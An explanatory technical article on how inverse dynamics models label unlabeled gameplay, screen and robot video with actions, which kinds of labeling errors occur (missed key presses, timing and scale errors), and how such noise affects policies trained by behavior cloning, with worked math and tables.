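# How errors in machine-generated action labels shape the behavior of imitation agents

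## How a labeling model turns unlabeled video into training data for an agent

An imitation agent is a program that learns to act by copying recorded behavior. Developers build such agents to play video games, operate desktop software and control robots. At each moment the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, and its policy, usually a neural network, chooses the next action, such as a key to press, a distance to move the mouse or an angle for a joint. The most direct way to train the policy is behavior cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Developers collect pairs of observations and actions from a demonstrator, then adjust the network until it gives a high probability to the action the demonstrator took for each observation.

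Behavior cloning depends on a record of the actions, and most recordings of people doing things don't include one. When OpenAI presented an agent for the building game Minecraft, it explained that online videos show what happened but not which keys and mouse movements produced it. Text does contain the actions, because the "action" a language model predicts is the next word on the page. Chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft are also exceptions, because online platforms log the moves.

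When no record of people's actions exists, developers have to pay for one. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft with a recorder running. They estimated that recording as much play as they later took from the web would have cost millions of dollars. Robot data takes longer to collect because a person usually has to steer the robot. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 14 people record 335 hours of computer games in one month. They contrasted this with a robot dataset of comparable size that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect.

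When labeled video is scarce, a labeling model trained on a small set of recordings with clean action labels can label a much larger set that has none. The model infers each action from its visible effects in the video. Some of the inferred labels are wrong, and the agent trains on those too.

### The procedure in three steps

Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) formally describe the method in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*. Developers start with a small set of logged transitions, each containing a state s, the action a that the demonstrator took there, and the next state s′. They also have a far larger set of pairs (s, s′) without the action.

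1. On the small set they train an inverse dynamics model h(a | s, s′), which gives the probability of each action in view of what the scene looked like before and after. Training minimizes the average of −log h(a | s, s′), which pushes up the probability of the actions in the log.
2. They run the finished model over the large set and write down an action for every pair, either the most probable one or a random draw from h.
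3. They train the policy π(a | s) by behavior cloning, minimizing the average of −log π(a | s), with the machine label standing where a logged action would be.

In the third step, the loss falls whenever the policy's prediction matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. The policy therefore learns to imitate the actions that the labeling model assigned to the demonstrator, including the wrong ones.

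### Why the labeling model may use later frames

The labeling model runs after the recording is over, so it can use the whole video to infer each action, while an agent must choose each action using only what it has observed so far. The policy is therefore π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where oₜ is the observation at time t, while the labeling model estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₙ) for a recording of n frames. A policy that received later frames in training would learn to infer each action from its effects, which haven't happened yet when the agent has to act.

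The labeling model relies mostly on those consequences, which appear in later frames. Choi and colleagues varied how much later video their model received and averaged the results over six games. With no later frames, it labeled 39% of keyboard actions correctly. Accuracy rose to 49% with 50 milliseconds of later video and 73% with 100 milliseconds, after which more video added little. The correlation between predicted and true horizontal mouse movement rose from 0.11 to 0.80 with the first 50 milliseconds.

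A labeling model needs a much longer stretch of video to identify some actions. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, which describes a system for operating computers, gives the example of copying text, where a labeling model cannot identify the copy command until the pasted text appears. The number of actions a labeling model can recover therefore depends partly on how much video it processes at once.

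Seeing future frames also makes labeling easier to learn than acting. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same contractor data, the labeling model was about two orders of magnitude more data-efficient. They attributed this to game mechanics being far simpler than the range of things people do in a game. Morin and colleagues thought the result needed more explanation, since the labeling model, an inverse dynamics model, has twice as many inputs as a policy and would normally need more data. They gave two reasons: the correct labeling rule is often less complex than the demonstrator's policy, and it is often less random. For example, if half of all players turn left at a fork in a tunnel and half turn right, no amount of data will let a policy predict the turn, but the labeling model can infer it from how the view shifts in the next frame. Both reasons depend on the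 environment, and where they don't hold, developers gain little over cloning the small logged set directly.

### From simulated toys to Minecraft

In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) combined labeling and cloning on four simulated control tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged "ant" run. The observations were lists of numbers such as positions and speeds, not video, and the method used no record of a demonstrator's actions. The agent moved at random, recorded what each movement did, and trained an inverse dynamics model on that experience, using 1,000 steps for the pole and 500,000 for the ant. It then labeled each step of an expert's trajectory with the most probable action and learned to imitate the expert from those labels.

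The agent matched the expert on the pole task. On the ant task, it came close to a leading method that had access to the expert's actions, but it did worse than the competing methods at driving a car up a hill. Torabi and colleagues also proposed an optional loop in which the agent gathers more experience with its new policy and uses it to retrain the labeling model.

Baker and colleagues did away with repeatedly retraining the labeling model on the agent's own experience. They argued that a model trained that way improves only on situations the agent reaches, so poor exploration limits the quality of the labels. Because human contractors reach most of the relevant parts of Minecraft, Baker and colleagues trained the labeling model once, on 1,962 hours of logged play, and kept it fixed. Any mistake the model has learned therefore recurs throughout the data.

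The labeling model has about half a billion parameters and takes in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play. Frames near either end of this window lack context on one side, so the developers kept only the labels for the middle 64 and slid the window along to label the rest. The model predicts whether each key is pressed and sorts mouse movement into 11 bins per axis. Keyword searches found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. A filter removed segments with logos, inset pictures of the player or other game modes, leaving about 70,000 hours to label.

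The policy that Baker and colleagues cloned from these labels has nearly the same architecture as the labeling model, but it doesn't use later frames. Without further training, it could chop down trees and turn the logs into planks. It built 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. A smaller version was trained further by imitation on early-game video and then by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and reward. It became the first agent to make a diamond pickaxe, succeeding in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

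On contractors' logged play held back from training, the labeling model reached 90.6% keypress accuracy and an R² of 0.97 for mouse movement, meaning its predictions accounted for 97% of the variance in the true movements. These figures are good, but they can't be computed for the 70,000 hours of web video, which have no logs to check against. The two sets of video seem to differ. During cloning, the policy's loss on held-out web video kept falling, while its loss on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the data. Baker and colleagues suspected a difference in the style of play or the look of the videos. The formal analysis by Morin and colleagues doesn't account for such a difference because it assumes both sets come from the same expert.

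Average scores can also overstate how well a labeling model works. Players touched neither keys nor mouse in 35% of frames, so a model that always predicted "no action" would be right on all of those frames without detecting a single event. R² squares the errors, so large camera turns affect it more than the fine movements that menus require.

### The size of current systems

Logged datasets have grown since, and labeled ones have grown faster. For FDM-1, the computer-operating system it announced in February 2026, Standard Intelligence trained a labeling model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, about twenty times OpenAI's set. It used that model to label 11 million hours of video and trained FDM-1 on a portion of them. Datasets for desktop games are smaller but more varied. Choi and colleagues added 1,055 hours of labeled YouTube play from 20 games to their own recordings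 from 31. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) reached 40,000 hours and more than 1,000 games by using videos in which players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen. The pressed buttons light up, so a labeling model can read the actions from the picture without inverse dynamics. The model still makes errors. In tests against logged input, its button accuracy was 96% per frame and its R² for the joysticks was 0.84. The developers masked the picture before cloning because the policy could otherwise have copied the actions from it.

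Robot developers now label synthetic video. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a video generator to produce clips of a humanoid robot performing 14 new tasks, and an inverse dynamics model to label the clips with actions. A policy trained on these clips averaged 43.2% success, compared with 11.2% for one trained on real recordings of the robot picking things up and putting them down. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns video of people into video of a robot before labeling it. Its developers then correct the wrist positions in the labels, because tracking the human hand locates the wrist better than the labeling model does. *VeriTouch* (2026) screens generated clips before labeling them.

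### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise is the difference between the labels in a training set and the true ones. A confusion matrix describes this noise. Each row gives the probability of each label that one true action may receive, so every row adds up to 1. Here is an invented matrix for a game with three actions.

| True action | Labeled "nothing" | Labeled "attack" | Labeled "use item" |
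|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attack | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Use item | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Suppose players do nothing in 60% of frames, attack in 30% and use an item in 10%. Overall accuracy is the average of the diagonal entries weighted by those shares: 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.928. The labeling model is right about 93% of the time even though it mislabels 30% of item uses.

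Under uniform noise, every action has the same chance ε of receiving a wrong label, and all wrong labels are equally likely. With K actions, the diagonal entries are 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). A labeling model with uniform errors and the same accuracy as the one above would have 0.928 on the diagonal and 0.036 everywhere else. A real labeling model is unlikely to err so evenly, but uniform noise keeps the mathematics simple, and experimenters can create it by replacing labels at random.

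The table shows noise that depends on the true action, which papers often call class-conditional noise. The labeling model misses item uses far more often than attacks, and it nearly always labels the missed uses "nothing". A single accuracy figure cannot reveal this difference. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) criticizes developers of labeling models for games for often reporting only aggregate accuracy, which can mask failures on rare actions.

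Noise can also vary by situation, in which case a single table shows only the average. If three quarters of item uses happen in open play, where the labeling model finds 90% of them, and one quarter happen in a menu, where it finds 10%, the average is still 0.70. But a policy trained on these labels gets hardly any examples of using an item in a menu. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) places the errors of inverse dynamics models mainly at the edges of the data, where reliable labels matter most, and calls label quality under-discussed. Timing can also concentrate errors in particular situations. Magne and colleagues noted that on-screen controllers lag slightly behind the player's hands. A constant lag leaves most labels intact but corrupts those on frames where a button is pressed or released.

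Uniform noise is random error. Repeatedly labeling item uses as "nothing" is systematic error, and so is missing the ones that happen in menus. An error is systematic if it depends on the situation as the policy sees it. If compression glitches in later frames mislead the labeling model, and the glitches are equally likely in every situation, the resulting errors are random to the policy, even though someone who had the later frames could predict them. Continuous actions such as joint angles can't be listed in a finite table, but their errors can still be divided into scatter around the true value and a steady offset from it.

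### Labeling as weak supervision

Weak supervision means training on labels from imperfect sources that require little human effort, such as keyword rules, heuristics or other models. Cloning a policy from machine labels is an example, because once the labeling model exists, labeling another hour of video takes only computation, and the model's developers know from held-out recordings that some of the labels will be wrong. Baker et al. and Morin et al. prefer the term "semi-supervised imitation learning", which refers to the mixture of labeled and unlabeled recordings. Both terms apply, but only "weak supervision" refers to the quality of the labels.

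A single model typically labels all the video, so developers can't estimate its error rate from disagreements among sources, as they can when weak supervision combines several. They can instead use the clean labels to build a confusion matrix, counting how often the model assigns each label to each true action. This works if the people who made the clean recordings behaved much like the people in the videos.

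## Which actions labeling models get wrong

### Errors by type of action

Labeling models for computer use detect clicks and scrolls far more reliably than key presses. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *VideoAgentTrek*, using a two-stage model they built to label software tutorials from YouTube. First, a detector identifies the type of each action in a screen recording and its start and end times. A second model then fills in the details, such as the coordinates of a click or the text someone typed.

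The detector's test set was 23 hours of recordings containing 20,282 known actions. In the results below, precision is the share of reported actions that happened, and recall is the share of real actions that the detector found. Typed text has its own row, so "key press" refers mainly to keys such as Enter or Escape.

| Action | True events | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 1,691 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
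| Click | 14,247 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Typed text | 2,040 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Drag | 1,462 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Key press | 842 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| All | 20,282 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The detector reported 177 key presses, of which about 70 were real, and missed roughly 770. This hardly affects the overall scores in the bottom row, because 70% of the events are clicks. If the detector had missed every key press, overall recall would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. Each miss leaves a gap in the training data. For example, a dialog box may be open at one step and gone at the next, with no recorded action to explain it. This could matter for safety if the missing key press canceled something.

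*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test in which models name the action that happened between two screenshots, has almost the same imbalance. Clicks make up 70.8% of its 1,550 samples, so a model that always answered "click" would be 70.8% accurate. The benchmark therefore uses macro-F1, which averages F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over the types of action, weighting each type equally. Always answering "click" would give an F1 of 0.83 on clicks and zero on the other four types, for a macro-F1 of 0.17. The detector in the table above has an overall F1 of 0.78 but a macro-F1 of only 0.64.

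Lu and colleagues checked the second stage by hand. Reviewers compared the frames before and after 500 actions in web tutorials and judged 65.8% of the inferred details correct. The share was 73.5% for scrolls and 71.3% for clicks, but only about 36% for key presses and drags, though the sample included just 47 key presses and 22 drags. Nobody had logged the true actions, so "correct" means only that the inferred action could plausibly have produced the change on screen. An inferred click on the save icon would pass even if the person had saved the file with a shortcut. The check also didn't cover actions the model missed.

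### Errors by key and by game

In games, too, overall accuracy can hide errors on rare actions. Pillai and colleagues trained small labeling models for the racing game Trackmania to recognize five keys: accelerate, brake, left, right and a reset key that returns the car to the start. Two of their models had the same accuracy, 92.9%. One also received optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moved between frames, and its F1 on the reset key was 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the other. This difference had little effect on accuracy because players press reset only once per attempt, and in every other frame a model is correct if it predicts no reset.

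Their best model reached 93.8% accuracy, with an F1 of 0.92 for accelerating, 0.69 for braking and 0.62 for resetting. When they applied the same method to the first-person game Cyberpunk 2077, accuracy fell only to 91.1%, but macro-F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.62. These models learned from an hour of play or less, so larger ones may well do better on every key.

Choi and colleagues trained a much larger model on many games at once. Its keyboard accuracy varied widely from game to game.

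| Game | In the training set? | Keyboard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brotato | Yes | 86% |
| Apex Legends | Yes | 77% |
| Stardew Valley | Yes | 74% |
| Core Keeper | Yes | 70% |
| Grand Theft Auto V | Yes | 70% |
| Minecraft | Yes | 61% |
| Battlefield 6 | No | 48% |
| Ogu and the Secret Forest | No | 28% |

(The text of the paper gives 63% for Battlefield 6, but its table of results gives 48%.)

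This measure is stricter than most. Choi and colleagues divide the recording into 50-millisecond intervals and ignore those in which no key event occurred or was predicted, so correctly predicting idle time doesn't raise the score. A key press predicted one interval late counts as two errors, a missed press in one interval and a false one in the next. This strictness may partly explain why the 61% in Minecraft is so far below the 90.6% that Baker and colleagues reported for the same game.

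Accuracy for mouse buttons is much higher, at 92% or more in all six familiar games, but it probably reflects mostly something easier than detecting clicks, such as recognizing when the buttons didn't change. Without later video, a model can't see what a click did and should struggle to detect it, yet accuracy for mouse buttons still averages 96%. Keyboard accuracy falls to 39% under the same condition.

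### Actions that leave no trace

Lu and colleagues blamed subtle visual evidence for their detector's trouble with keys. Typing a "K" makes the letter appear on the screen, but some key presses, such as Escape with nothing open, have no visible effect. Pillai and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where steering hardly changes the picture if the car is scraping along a wall.

When a recording shows no evidence of an action, a labeling model can only leave the action out or guess. The documentation for p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, a downloadable model that labels screen recordings, warns that it can miss actions that have no visual effect and can also invent them. Guesses are likely to follow habits in the training data. If people usually press Enter after filling in a search box, the model may add an Enter keypress where someone clicked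 the search button instead.

Some actions do leave a trace, but not in the frames the model receives. The p(doom) model works from ten screenshots taken over two seconds, and Lu and colleagues trained their detector on ten-second clips at four frames per second. Such inputs miss a menu that opens and closes between two frames, as well as the result of a copy command if the person pastes the text half a minute later.

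### Changes with more than one possible cause

Labeling models can confuse actions that have the same result, such as using a copy shortcut and choosing the copy command in a menu. The only clue to which one the person used may be a menu that was briefly open or the position of the cursor. In some systems, the correct label doesn't exist. The labeling scheme in *Watch and Learn* (2026), which covers web browsing, has six actions: click, release, scroll, type, wait and move. None is a keyboard shortcut, so the model has to give a shortcut some other label, however clear the video is.

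The p(doom) model can confuse Cmd with Ctrl. It was trained on recordings of macOS, where Cmd+C copies text. On Windows the shortcut is Ctrl+C, but the copied text looks the same, so the model could repeatedly mislabel Ctrl as Cmd in Windows videos. Its reported F1 of 0.86 wouldn't reflect these errors, because all 44 test clips also come from macOS.

A labeling model that has learned to associate movement with a pressed key may also label momentum as an action. For example, a car keeps rolling after the driver lifts off the accelerator, and a game's camera can keep drifting after the player stops steering it. Pillai and colleagues gave their model longer clips, 0.8 seconds instead of 0.25, but it did no better. They suggest that future models need to track the game's state over longer periods and represent its scenes in three dimensions.

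In three-dimensional games, the camera and the character move separately, which may make sideways movement harder to label. In a first-person game, the picture shifts sideways whether the player steps sideways or turns to look. In Cyberpunk 2077, F1 was 0.79 for the forward key and 0.71 for the backward key, but only 0.57 for left and 0.54 for right. The lower scores for left and right fit this explanation, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

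Ambiguity causes more errors when a model predicts each action separately. Standard Intelligence found that typos were extremely common in the labels when it trained its model with a standard loss. One likely reason is that several letters can appear between two frames, and separate best guesses for each keystroke may spell a word nobody typed. The company switched to a model that first predicts the keystrokes it is most confident about, then uses them to predict the rest.

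### Rare actions

In the *VideoAgentTrek* test, clicks were 17 times as common as key presses. If a click and a key press were equally likely to produce a certain change on screen, a model that always chooses the most probable label would call every such change a click. It would be right 94% of the time but would mislabel every key press that produced the change.

Trackmania players accelerate about four times as often as they steer either way, so Pillai and colleagues showed the model more clips containing rare keys and trained it to maximize the average F1 across keys. Reset and brake still had the lowest scores.

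Rarity explains only part of the pattern. In the 154 hours of recordings used to train the *VideoAgentTrek* detector, key events were the second most common type, at 18%. Scrolls made up only 6%, yet the detector found 80% of the scrolls in its test. The comparison isn't exact, because the developers merged runs of short events, and some of the key events may have ended up as typed text. Still, a scroll moves most of the page, and that seems to matter more than the number of training examples.

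### Errors of timing

A labeling model can identify the right action but assign it to the wrong moment. If it labels a click on a link half a second late, the training data may pair the click with the page that the link opened. The *VideoAgentTrek* test misses most such errors because it counts a detection as correct if it overlaps the true action at all.

The p(doom) model assigns each action to the last frame before its effect appears. This works well when the computer responds at once. But if a program takes 600 milliseconds to respond to a click, the click is labeled three frames late, because the frames are 200 milliseconds apart. Labels would therefore be consistently late for slow programs. The documentation also warns that fine timing can be noisy.

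Accuracy per frame makes timing errors look small. Chopping one log from a tree in Minecraft takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions, or three seconds with the button held down. If a labeling model marks the press as starting and ending one frame late, it still labels 59 of the 60 frames correctly. The two frames it gets wrong, one at the start and one just after the end, are where the player decided to do something different.

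### Footage unlike the training set

Games differ in how far the view turns for a given mouse movement, and players can adjust the setting. When Choi and colleagues applied their model to Battlefield 6, a game not in its training data, the mouse movements it inferred were off by a factor of about 3.1 horizontally and 3.6 vertically, though their measure doesn't show whether they were too large or too small. When they gave the model a short sample of the game first, the factors dropped to 1.07 and 1.05.

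The sample corrected a constant error in the scale of mouse movements but did not reduce the scatter. The correlation between inferred and true horizontal movement was 0.57 both before and after calibration. Keyboard accuracy rose only from 48% to 53%.

Scripted training data also has gaps. For *Watch and Learn*, a program generated examples by browsing the web at random. It always scrolled 500 pixels and typed only text drawn from a list of about 5,000 common English words, but people scroll by varying amounts and type names, passwords and computer code.

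The people in a video can also differ from those in the training set. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) recorded sighted, blind and low-vision people doing tasks on a computer. Sighted users averaged 52 mouse actions and 21 key presses per task. Blind and low-vision users averaged 179 key presses, many of them repeated presses of Tab or the arrow keys, and did not use a mouse. A labeling model that found 8% of key presses would miss nearly everything these users did, though this is an extrapolation from two separate studies. Some of this footage might not even reach the labeling model. Lu and colleagues kept only stretches of video in which a cursor was visible in at least 80% of frames, a rule that could remove work done entirely from the keyboard.

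### Robot wrists, fingers and grip

A robot's action consists of many numbers, and a labeling model can predict some of them well and others poorly. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* kept the labeling model's finger angles but replaced its wrist position. The new position, the only value taken from a reconstruction of the person's hand, was more accurate than the labeling model's. The arm angles were then recalculated to match.

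When the developers trained a policy without this correction, success fell from 75.9% to 65.2% on tasks that also had real robot demonstrations, and from 73.0% to 48.0% on tasks that had none. They said the second drop was larger because the policy depends more on machine labels for new tasks, and because many of the movements in those tasks lie outside the labeling model's training data.

Hand reconstruction can also produce worse labels. When the developers derived all the robot's movements from the reconstructed hand and replayed them in simulation, the robot completed 34.8% of episodes, compared with 69.7% using labels from their own method. With the reconstructed movements, the robot's hand got close to the object but often failed to grasp it.

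Other errors come from what the camera or the training data leaves out. Video doesn't show how hard a hand is squeezing, so the labels contain no information about force. The labeling model always predicts that the robot's neck and base are still, because they never moved in its training recordings. If they moved in a new video, every label for them would be wrong.

### The kind of noise these errors resemble

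These errors are better described as noise that depends on the true action than as uniform noise. Uniform noise would give every action the same recall, but the *VideoAgentTrek* detector finds 80% of scrolls and 8% of key presses. A confusion matrix would capture much of this dependence.

But most of the causes also depend on the situation. Whether a labeling model recognizes a steering key depends on whether the car is against a wall. The Cmd and Ctrl error depends on the operating system, the late click depends on how quickly a program responds, and the error in mouse movement depends on the game's settings. These errors therefore most closely match noise that varies by situation. Most of these circumstances are visible on the screen, so the errors are largely systematic for a policy that takes the screen as input. Some typos and the scatter that remained in Battlefield 6 after calibration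 may be closer to random error.

It is less clear how much the errors vary within a single game or program, because the published scores are mostly averages for one action or one game. They don't show, for example, whether missed key presses are spread evenly or concentrated in menus. Precision and recall also don't show which wrong label a missed action received, or whether it received one at all.

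## What the trained policy learns, and what random errors cost

### The policy learns an average of the labels

Similar situations recur in a large set of video, often with different labels, so a policy can't match every label. The best it can do is learn how often each label goes with each situation. Morin and colleagues derived the resulting policy for the ideal case of unlimited unlabeled video. Let v(s′ | s) be how often state s′ follows state s in the video. The trained policy π̂ is then:

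π̂(a | s) = Σ v(s′ | s) · h(a | s, s′), summed over all next states s′

The policy's probability of an action is the labeling model's probability of that action, averaged over the next states and weighted by how often each occurs. If the labeling model processes a longer stretch of video, s′ stands for all the later frames.

To see why, call the average on the right m(a | s). In situation s, the policy's expected loss is −Σ m(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the actions. This equals the entropy of m, which training can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(m ‖ π) = Σ m log(m/π), which measures how far the distribution π is from m. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when π equals m.

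Suppose a dialog box is open. In 75% of recordings it has closed by the next frame, and in the rest it stays open. The frames don't show whether the person pressed Enter or clicked "OK", so when the box closes, the labeling model assigns a probability of 0.8 to Enter and 0.2 to a click. When the box stays open, it assigns a probability of 1 to "nothing". The policy learns to press Enter with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, to click with probability 0.15 and to wait with probability 0.25.

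If people really do close the box with Enter 80% of the time, this policy matches them exactly. Yet if developers draw each label at random from the model's probabilities, 32% of the labels on closing boxes are wrong, because some Enters are labeled as clicks and some clicks as Enters. Always choosing the most probable label would cut the error rate to 20%, but the policy would then never click, so it would imitate people less faithfully even though its labels were more accurate. Baker and colleagues drew their labels at random, whereas Torabi and colleagues used the most probable action.

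This works only if 0.8 is the right figure for the people in the video. The labeling model learned it from the people in the logged recordings, and if those people press Enter more often than the people in the video, the policy will too.

Instead of training a separate policy, some agents use a video model to generate a likely next frame, then an inverse dynamics model to infer the action that leads to it. Morin and colleagues showed that with unlimited unlabeled video, this approach produces the same policy as training on machine-generated action labels.

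### A bound on the policy's error

Let π* be the demonstrator's policy and h*(a | s, s′) the true probability of each action given both states. If the labeling model has learned h* exactly, the averaging formula gives back π*. For an imperfect labeling model, Morin and colleagues proved that the policy is, on average, no further from the demonstrator than the labeling model is from h*:

average of KL(π* ‖ π̂) over s ≤ average of KL(h* ‖ h) over s and s′

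The proof compares two joint distributions of the action and the next state, given s. The true distribution is p(a, s′ | s) = v(s′ | s) · h*(a | s, s′), and the labels imply the distribution q(a, s′ | s) = v(s′ | s) · h(a | s, s′).

1. Both contain the same factor v, which cancels in the ratio p/q. The average divergence of q from p is therefore the right-hand side of the bound.
2. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their action probabilities plus the average divergence between their next-state probabilities once the action is known.
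3. Summed over next states, p gives π*(a | s) and q gives π̂(a | s), so the action part is the left-hand side of the bound. The next-state part can't be negative, and dropping it leaves the inequality.

The dropped part represents labeling errors that cancel out. At the tunnel fork, for example, half of all players turn each way. If the labeling model gives the correct turn a probability of 0.9 each time, its divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. But the policy learns to make each turn with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the players exactly. If every player turns left instead, the errors don't cancel, so the policy turns left with probability 0.9 and its divergence is also 0.105.

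The bound assumes unlimited unlabeled video, a policy network large enough to represent the average, and training that finds the best fit. It also assumes that the logged and unlabeled recordings come from the same demonstrator in the same environment, which is often untrue in practice. The bound is an average over the situations the demonstrator visits, so it allows large errors in rare situations and doesn't cover those an agent reaches through its own mistakes.

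Developers can't compute KL(h* ‖ h) directly, because they don't know h*. For discrete actions, though, the labeling model's average loss on held-out logged recordings is at least as large, so it can replace the divergence in the bound. Accuracy can't be used this way, because it ignores how much probability the model gave to the actions it got wrong. If a model gives zero probability to an action that people sometimes take, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Labeling with only the most probable action makes the divergence infinite if those labels are sometimes wrong.

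### Why a small logged set can be enough

The bound shows that a good labeling model leads to a good policy. Labeling therefore beats cloning the logged recordings directly if the labeling model learns faster than the cloned policy from the same number of logged actions. Morin and colleagues proposed that it does so because the labeling rule is simpler and less random than the demonstrator's policy, and they tested both explanations in small mazes.

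In a maze, subtracting the old position from the new one gives the move, so a labeling model needs only a linear rule. With enough examples, such a model reached perfect accuracy in every maze up to 50 by 50 squares. A linear policy never did, because the right move depends on the route through the maze. When the goal varied between recordings, the policy also needed the goal's location, but the labeling model didn't.

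To test the effect of randomness in the demonstrator's moves, the researchers used an open 20-by-20 grid. The demonstrator had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and any mix of moves to the right and down was equally good. The more randomly the demonstrator mixed them, the less often a policy cloned from a few logged moves reached the goal in time. Randomness hurt labeling much less, because each move was still obvious from the next position.

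The advantage of labeling over direct cloning shrinks when actions have no visible effect. In another version of the maze, the agent sometimes stayed in place whatever action it took. For those steps, the labeling model could only predict the action from the demonstrator's habits, which is also the policy's task. When the agent never moved, labeling and direct cloning performed the same.

The next experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 simple arcade-style games, with 2.6 million unlabeled transitions and a varying number of logged ones. Labeling outperformed cloning "by a few orders of magnitude" in nine of the games. This presumably refers to the number of logged transitions needed, since the scores were normalized. In the other seven, the gains were small or absent. Gains were larger on average in games where the character moves only when the player acts. Gravity, momentum and moving platforms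 make the cause of a movement harder to infer.

Labeling also usually beat cloning in simulated robot tasks, where the logged set was about 5% of the demonstrations. The margin was especially large for pushing a T-shaped block, because the "action" in that task is the pusher's position. Labeling did slightly worse than combining a video model with an inverse dynamics model, though the two should be equal in theory. Morin and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had a limited amount of unlabeled video.

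They also found a way to use fewer logged actions. An existing method, LAPO, learns from unlabeled video to summarize the change between two frames as a code. It trains a policy to predict these codes, then uses the logged set to translate them into real actions. Their version, LAPO+, translates the codes first, which turns the network that produces them into a labeling model, and then trains the policy on its labels. LAPO+ consistently beat LAPO in the games. Both often did far better than ordinary labeling when there were few logged actions, but tended to do worse when there were many.

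### Uniform errors leave the ranking of actions intact

The averaging formula also gives the effect of random errors. Under uniform noise, a share e of the labels is wrong and each of the K − 1 wrong labels is equally likely, so the policy learns:

π̂(a | s) = (1 − e) · π*(a | s) + e/(K − 1) · (1 − π*(a | s))

Collecting the terms that contain π* gives:

π̂(a | s) = e/(K − 1) + [1 − eK/(K − 1)] · π*(a | s)

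The first term is the same for every action, so the policy gives higher probability to actions the demonstrator prefers as long as the bracket is positive. This holds when e is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two actions and about 91% for the 11 mouse-movement bins that Baker and colleagues used. The limit for 11 bins is high because uniform errors are spread over many wrong labels, so no single wrong label becomes more common than the right one.

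Suppose a demonstrator takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 40% of the labels are wrong at random. The policy learns 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. The order stays the same, but the first action's lead over the second falls from 0.30 to 0.12. Random errors pull the probabilities closer together, so identifying the best action takes more data.

With only two actions, the error rates can differ. Let p be the chance that action A is labeled B, and q the chance that B is labeled A. The policy's probability of A is then q + (1 − p − q) · π*(A | s). If p + q is below 1, the policy still gives A a higher probability in situations where the demonstrator was more likely to choose it. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on identifying cosmic particles, notes that the only difficulty in this case is finding the right cutoff between the two classes.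 The cutoff stays at one half when p and q are equal. If they differ, the errors favor one action, so they are systematic.

### How much more data random errors require

Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to remove the effect of such errors from the training loss. As *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the method, it replaces the ordinary loss with one that has the same expected value as the loss on clean labels. If ℓ(A) is the usual loss when the correct action is A, the corrected loss for an example labeled A is:

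[(1 − q) · ℓ(A) − p · ℓ(B)] / (1 − p − q)

The loss for an example labeled B swaps A with B and p with q. If 30% of labels are wrong in each direction, the loss for an example labeled A is 1.75 · ℓ(A) − 0.75 · ℓ(B). The negative term compensates for examples mislabeled A.

Dividing by 1 − p − q also magnifies chance variation in the data. The error in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so developers need about 1/(1 − p − q)² times as many to reach the same precision. They need more data even without the corrected loss. If the demonstrator is 10 percentage points more likely to choose A in one situation than in another, 30% noise in each direction shrinks the difference in the labels to 4 points. Detecting a 4-point difference takes about 6.25 times as much data as detecting a 10-point one.

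| Wrong labels in each direction | Data needed, compared with clean labels | What 70,000 hours would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 times | 44,800 hours |
| 20% | 2.78 times | 25,200 hours |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 11,200 hours |
| 40% | 25 times | 2,800 hours |

The last column uses the amount of Minecraft video that Baker and colleagues labeled, and treats it as a series of choices between two actions with purely random errors. This simplification helps explain why labeling can be worthwhile. Even at 40% noise, the labeled video would be worth more than their 1,962 hours of logged data. At 45%, the errors would reduce its value by a factor of 100, to only 700 hours.

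Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached more than 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Peer Loss Functions* points out that most such methods require the error rates as input. For a labeling model, a confusion matrix built from clean labels provides these rates.

### Choosing the top action or sampling

The effect of random errors also depends on how the agent uses its policy. If the agent always takes the most probable action, uniform errors below the limit do no harm once there is enough data, because the most probable action is still the right one. If it samples actions from the policy's probabilities, it reproduces the errors. When a demonstrator always does the same thing and 10% of the labels are wrong, a sampling agent does something else 10% of the time. The Minecraft agent takes 20 actions per second, so this rate would mean two wrong actions per second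 on average. Training on more video doesn't help, because the policy only matches the noisy labels more closely.

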